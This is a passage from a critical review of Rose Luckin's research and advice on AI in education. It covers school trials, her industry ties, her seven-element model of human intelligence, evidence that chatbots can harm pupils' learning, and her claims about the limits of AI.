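At Caterham Prep, pupils used a custom AI tool that gave them feedback during lessons. The school ran three studies, changing its approach as it went. The pupils who used the tool most reported the largest gains in independence and in control over their learning. But the second study found "virtually no measurable impact". Without constant encouragement from the lead researcher, most teachers and pupils stopped using the tool. Technical faults put some older pupils off permanently, and children in roughly years 3 and 4 needed a lot of adult help.

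The second study is probably the best guide to what another school should expect, since few schools have a deputy head with time to keep everyone using a new tool. The gains among frequent users are harder to interpret because they were self-reported, and pupils who were already independent may have used the tool more. Luckin's slides don't include the number of pupils or the size of the gains, but they give the disappointing result as much space as the good ones, which is unusual in edtech presentations.

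Stretford High tried AI in writing lessons with teaching assistants who support pupils with special educational needs, many of whom are also from poorer families. The tool gave pupils individual feedback, which freed the assistants to help others. One boy who needed constant reassurance about how many marks each part of a question was worth could get it without calling the teacher. The tool also gave subject knowledge to assistants covering an unfamiliar subject.

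But some pupils depend on an adult's face and tone of voice to feel safe, and software could not replace that. Pupils still needed help to use the tool, and those using it risked missing what the teacher was telling the rest of the class. These are a school's observations of its own trial. They are useful to another school planning something similar, but they can't show whether the pupils' writing improved.

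### Commercial ties

Luckin advises the public and governments on AI in education while working with companies that make educational AI and selling services to schools that use it. The same organisations recur across her work. Lakhani's Century Tech was in one of the first EDUCATE cohorts. Nord Anglia helped fund the institute, and Luckin has also worked on a project for it. BESA contributed to EDUCATE and helps run the Bett Awards, which honoured her in 2025. Her CV lists an advisory role with Cambridge University Press and Assessment.

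She and the organisations have been open about these ties, and there is no evidence that the ties changed her advice. But an adviser who earns a living by helping schools use AI has less reason to tell a school that it could do without AI.

Academics have mostly debated this as a problem for their profession, without singling Luckin out. *Suggestions for guidance by academics who collaborate with digital companies*, a commentary on a 2025 article by Bourgaize and colleagues, cites earlier work by Kucirkova and Sonia Livingstone on whether academics should work with such companies at all. The commentary favours clear guidance for these collaborations and argues that those in edtech have already put much of what is needed in place. Livingstone was on the institute's advisory council.

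Critics see the institute's framework as part of a wave of AI ethics codes, many of them backed by technology companies, that take the spread of AI for granted and reduce ethics to a list of rules. This criticism has some merit. The framework's checklists help a school buy AI carefully, and the institute also urged governments to guarantee every learner a device and an internet connection, which would help poorer children and enlarge the market for some of the institute's funders. But the framework's demands on suppliers apply to those funders too, and a school that can't name an educational goal for a product has a good reason not to buy it.

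Luckin argues for working with industry because companies build most of the technology that children use, so research that never reaches those companies has little effect on classrooms. Small companies can't afford to employ researchers, and she has watched academics build good tools that never became products. She also warns schools about sales pressure. She told Talking Teachers that technology companies are keen for schools to concentrate on the technology because they want to sell it.

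This is a good argument for collaboration, but a weaker one for letting the people who develop or promote a product also judge whether it works. Luckin's years with EDUCATE gave her knowledge of the industry that few academics have. Still, if EVR wants schools to trust its results, it would do best to have an outside team run the next trial, with a comparison group, and publish whatever they find.

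## Her books and public advice on AI and human intelligence

Luckin made an early public case for AI in education in *Intelligence Unleashed* (Luckin, Holmes and colleagues, 2016). Its publisher, Pearson, sells courseware and assessment, and employed two of its four authors. Luckin and her co-authors wrote that they were impatient with the state of their field. After nearly thirty years of research, they said, it was still "a cottage industry", and many of its best ideas never left the lab.

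### A tutor for every learner

*Intelligence Unleashed* explains to readers outside universities how a tutoring program works. A typical program combines three stores of knowledge, called models. The domain model covers the subject, such as how to add fractions. The pedagogical model covers teaching, such as when to let a pupil make a mistake before explaining. The learner model records what the program has inferred about the pupil.

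Suppose a girl adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. The program can match her answer to the common mistake of adding the tops and bottoms separately, then choose a hint. Her next attempt updates the learner model. Ecolab worked in much this way. Some programs also show the learner model to the pupil and teacher, which can prompt the pupil to think about how she is learning. A program built like this can give the reason for each decision, whereas one based on machine learning often can't.

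Luckin and her co-authors wanted every learner to have such a tutor and every teacher to have an AI assistant. Other software would form groups for joint work and alert the teacher when a discussion went off topic. Continuous analysis of pupils' work would replace what they called "stop-and-test" exams. Teachers would stay in charge and help design the tools. To achieve this, the report proposed challenge prizes, a research agency modelled on the American defence agency DARPA, and learner models that developers could share, since building one could take a year.

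The report also warned that a digital companion might keep a lifelong record of a child's failures and that a classroom assistant might be used to spy on the teacher. It offered no solution to either problem. It acknowledged that the field needed much better evidence from real classrooms, so it is best read as an argument for investing in AI tutors rather than as proof that they work.

### Seven elements of human intelligence

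In *Exploring the future of learning*, Luckin explained that she wrote *Machine Learning and Human Intelligence* (2018) because it bothered her that people talked about AI as if it had human intelligence. The book divides human intelligence into seven connected elements. She defines them briefly in *Human Intelligence (HI) as the Focus of Attention* (2019) and compares people with machines in two undated essays, *Preparing for an #AI world* and *How AI is Changing Schooling, Learning, and the New Forms of Intelligence(s)*.

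To see what the elements mean in a classroom, imagine pupils trying to find out why fish have died in a local stream:

| Element | Meaning | In the stream project | Luckin's view of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary academic intelligence | Knowledge of the world, connected across subjects | Combining biology, chemistry and geography | AI excels at this |
| Meta-knowing intelligence | Understanding what knowledge is and what makes evidence good | Asking whether one water sample is enough to blame a farm | Beyond AI |
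| Social intelligence | Working with other people and learning from them | Agreeing on a test that could settle an argument | AI cannot reach the human level |
| Metacognitive intelligence | Knowing about and managing one's own thinking | Noticing that one has stopped concentrating on the data | AI cannot develop this awareness |
| Meta-subjective intelligence | Recognising and managing emotions and motivation | Carrying on after a test fails | AI can simulate emotions but not feel them |
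| Meta-contextual intelligence | Understanding how surroundings, people and one's own body affect thinking | Realising that the group suspects the farm because the whole village does | AI has great trouble with this |
| Accurate perceived self-efficacy | Judging correctly what one can do, alone and with help | Knowing that one can test the water alone but needs help with the graph | Unavailable to AI |

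Luckin considers the last element the most important. It resembles Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, except that the learner makes the estimates. Ecolab made them for the child, but Luckin now wants children to learn to make their own.

In her plan for schools, AI would teach numeracy, literacy and basic subject knowledge. Teachers would then have more time for debate and group problem-solving, which develop the other elements. AI would also analyse pupils' data to show when someone needed help.

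Luckin also says that AI can help measure all seven elements. Her example is a study with Cukurova that tracked eye and hand movements during group work. Group members' movements matched more often when an independent expert judged the group to be collaborating well. This is useful evidence about one element, but it is far from measuring all seven. The method would also require schools to record children very closely, and the ethics institute she co-founded advised schools to justify any surveillance.

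The model is a sensible reminder of what exams leave out. Establishing whether it describes seven separate abilities would require test results from many learners, which Luckin's short accounts of the model don't include.

Reviewers liked the book. Freedman (2018), in *Machine learning and human intelligence*, found it "not an easy read" but very rewarding. Citing its point that AI lacks metacognition, he warned that a school that accepts a program's recommendation about a child on trust may have no good reason for a decision that affects the child's future. Ian Cunningham, in SML College's *Machine learning and human intelligence* (July 2019), praised the book's "balanced and sophisticated analysis", but said he wasn't independent, because Luckin had done research with the college's students, some of which is in the book. Neither reviewer asked whether the seven elements could be tested.

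### Advising Parliament and preparing teachers

Luckin was specialist adviser to the House of Commons Education Committee for its inquiry into the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a name for the current wave of automation and digital technology. Specialist advisers help MPs understand a subject, but the MPs decide what to recommend. She also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI in 2017 and a Commons one in 2023.

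In *Preparing for an #AI world*, Luckin argues that forecasts of job losses are of limited use to education policy because they disagree so much. She compares planning for AI to driving on an unfamiliar road in fog, where a good car and a capable driver matter more than a map. She considers decision-makers in education very averse to risk and thinks avoiding big changes is the greater risk.

Luckin has also long advised teaching the public about AI. In a lecture at Gresham College, Luckin (2019) argued that this was crucial because "regulation will never be enough". Five years later she called some of the questions policymakers asked her "incredibly naive". She also recalled a policy workshop where Becta, a former government agency for educational technology, asked participants who was responsible for changing the education system. Most voted for "society as a whole". Luckin didn't, and thought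 the others had chosen it because nobody wanted the responsibility.

By late 2024 she was also worried about the speed of change. She told Talking Teachers that politicians and regulators were slightly too keen on innovation and that she would put safety first, even if it slowed innovation. Her reason was that she thought society had got social media wrong, partly because users didn't know that algorithms were manipulating them. She thought Australia's plan to ban under-16s from social media was probably sensible.

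*AI for School Teachers* (2022), which Luckin wrote with Karine George and Mutlu Cukurova, took her advice to the people who would have to carry it out. She calls teachers "AI-ready" once they have a basic understanding of AI, and thinks they should then learn the skills their own jobs require. In the Talking Teachers interview, she named five things that new teachers need:

- an understanding of AI as part of digital technology generally
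- data literacy
- the habit of collecting evidence
- an approach to AI that starts from teaching methods
- help with managing change

The third is the easiest to start with. Before trying a tool, a teacher writes down its likely benefits and problems, what it requires, and what evidence would show whether it helped.

### Effort and learning since ChatGPT

Luckin's main worry about generative AI is that its sellers promise to make life effortless. "When did you last learn something effortlessly?" she asked on Talking Teachers. She thinks people are naturally lazy and that educators will find it very hard to make extra mental effort attractive. Schools add to the problem by often presenting AI as a way to reduce workload.

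In an essay for Cambridge, Luckin warns of "AI-assisted incompetence", in which people use tools brilliantly but can no longer think well without them. In her July 2026 keynote, she cited three studies as early evidence. In one, students who used a chatbot made less mental effort and produced weaker arguments than students who used a search engine. In another, students who wrote essays with AI showed less brain activity and remembered less.

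The third is the most useful to schools because it tested what pupils could do afterwards. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand maths students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to three groups. After a lesson, one group practised with only their books and notes. The second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had a safeguarded tutor, which used the same AI model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints that teachers had helped design and not to give away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

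| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Safeguarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Luckin cited only the 17% drop, though she added that the early evidence pointed to a way through the problem. The safeguarded tutor seems to be part of the solution, because it removed most of the harm. But it didn't make students better at maths than ordinary practice did, even though their practice scores were much higher. A school that judges a tutor by how well pupils do while using it could therefore be badly misled. Pupils could be misled too, since those with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. Luckin's seventh element is meant to prevent this kind of misjudgement.

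In 2024, Luckin said that AI in education would not be ready for randomised trials for a long time. The experiment also counts against that claim, since a randomised trial was the strongest evidence in her keynote two years later.

Luckin would start by changing assessment. In *Exploring the future of learning* she said that schools "treasure what we measure", and that British exams still test a lot of memorisation, which a basic chatbot can handle. She would let students use AI in some assessments, as long as the assessment still showed what they could do. By 2026 she was recommending that students show their prompts and reasoning, produce large pieces of work in stages, and explain their thinking aloud.

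In her keynote, Luckin cited a survey by Wonkhe, a higher-education publisher, in which 38% of 1,055 UK students admitted submitting work they couldn't fully explain. A spoken exam would quickly expose this, but a teacher with 150 pupils would need 25 hours to give each of them ten minutes.

Her advice to parents and schools depends on age. She says children under seven don't need AI at all. From seven to 11, adults should show it to them and talk about it instead of handing it over. Supervised use can begin at 12, where a tool's age limit allows. From 15, students can use AI more independently, but they need time set aside for thinking without it.

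### The 16% figure

Companies that sell AI tutors often cite the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 finding that one-to-one tutoring raised the average student two standard deviations above the average in ordinary classes, or ahead of about 98% of the students in them. Luckin points out in Social Science Space's *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (2026) that attempts to repeat the full effect have had mixed results.

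She then gives her own estimate, that AI tutors address "perhaps 16 percent of what it means to develop an intelligent ...". The essay doesn't show how she reached this figure, but it suggests two possible calculations. She says AI tutors deal with only the first of her seven elements, and one seventh is 14.3%. She also uses a list of 19 "acts of learning" by Andrew Manches and colleagues, which includes browsing, rehearsal, reflection and collaboration. In *How AI is Changing Schooling*, Luckin counts three that AI tutors mainly support: exposition, rehearsal and tutorial dialogue. Three out of 19 is 15.8%, so this is almost certainly how she reached her figure.

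The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the claim, because counting categories gives browsing the same weight as collaboration and the result depends on how one chooses to divide up learning. *Decoding Learning*, her 2012 review, used eight kinds of learning, so a tutor that supported two of them would score 25%. The essay also presents a share of the ways people learn as a share of human intelligence, though the two are different.

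The count of three is probably too low as well. The essay says that AI tutors cannot support social acts of learning, but ten years earlier *Intelligence Unleashed* had described software that helped groups collaborate, including artificial classmates that held deliberate misconceptions to start an argument. A program can also support metacognition without understanding its own thinking, for example by asking a child how she got her answer. Ecolab II supported metacognition with simple prompts, and Luckin's keynote, five months after the essay, suggested using a chatbot as a "metacognitive conversation partner".

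The essay is more convincing as a description of products that mainly explain and drill. A parent who pays for one can expect help with explanations and practice but would need to look elsewhere for the rest. That criticism applies to what companies have chosen to build, but the essay goes further and calls the gaps "not temporary limitations".

### Who will get a human teacher

Luckin has changed her mind most about inequality. In 2016 she and her co-authors expected AI tutors to become cheap enough to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils. In 2024 she told Talking Teachers that she had believed this passionately for 28 of her 30 years in the field, but that AI now seemed to be widening the gap, because people with more money can buy better AI tools and get better teaching about them. She still thinks AI could help disadvantaged learners, especially those with special educational needs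 or disabilities, if governments and organisations deliberately invest in this.

Her larger fear is unequal access to human teachers. Several years before the *Exploring the future of learning* interview, someone asked her to describe the worst future she could imagine for AI in education. She described poorer students learning mainly from machines, with "some bouncers" to keep order, while privileged students had human teachers and kept the technology in the background. At the time she thought this nightmare wouldn't happen, but by 2024 she thought it had become more likely.

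Luckin sees how AI could come to replace teachers through reasonable decisions. A country where millions of children have no school would find it hard to refuse an AI tutor for each of them. *Intelligence Unleashed* had argued that there was "a moral urgency to act" where there were no teachers. But if the tutors produced good results compared with no schooling, richer countries short of money might start replacing their teachers with them.

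This is a forecast, and the unequal access she points to does not yet show that schools are replacing teachers. But it is a reason to check, once AI tutoring reaches British schools, whether poorer pupils get the tutoring as well as time with a teacher or in place of some of that time.

### Her claims about AI

In her July 2026 keynote, Luckin listed reasoning from first principles among the things AI is not good at "and probably will not be soon". She argued that AI matches patterns from similar problems and that "truly novel problems expose this quickly".

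Four months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities recorded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Claude had no existing solution to copy, and it is hard to think of a better example of a truly novel problem, so Luckin's claim was wrong about the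 best AI systems.

Luckin's warning about everyday chatbots is easier to defend. They can still produce wrong answers that sound confident, and a pupil who can't tell a fluent answer from a correct one may believe them.

Luckin was more careful about AI's limits in 2024, when she said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were making her revisit her 2018 book. She still saw clear differences between human and artificial intelligence, but said "the boundaries are more blurred" and that one could reasonably argue that a model builds some representation of the world through its conversations. This view has held up better than her later, firmer statements. In the Cambridge essay, for example, she compares AI to a "brain in a vat" that has read everything and done nothing, and calls this a fundamental characteristic of how it works. The comparison is a poor guide to which tasks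 AI will be able to do, though she may be right that AI has no lived experience, which a mathematical proof can't settle.

In a 2019 talk, *Is education ready for AI*, Luckin recalled that researchers once thought they had solved intelligence when a computer won at chess, but then found that seeing was much harder. She concluded that schools shouldn't necessarily concentrate on what AI can automate. Yet computers have since become good at recognising images, so a school that built its curriculum around AI's weaknesses would have to keep rewriting it.

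Her argument about effort and her fear about inequality don't depend on AI being weak. A chatbot that never made a mistake could still do a pupil's practice for her, and the pupil would learn no more from it. The better AI tutors become, the easier it will be for a government to decide that poor children can manage without a teacher.
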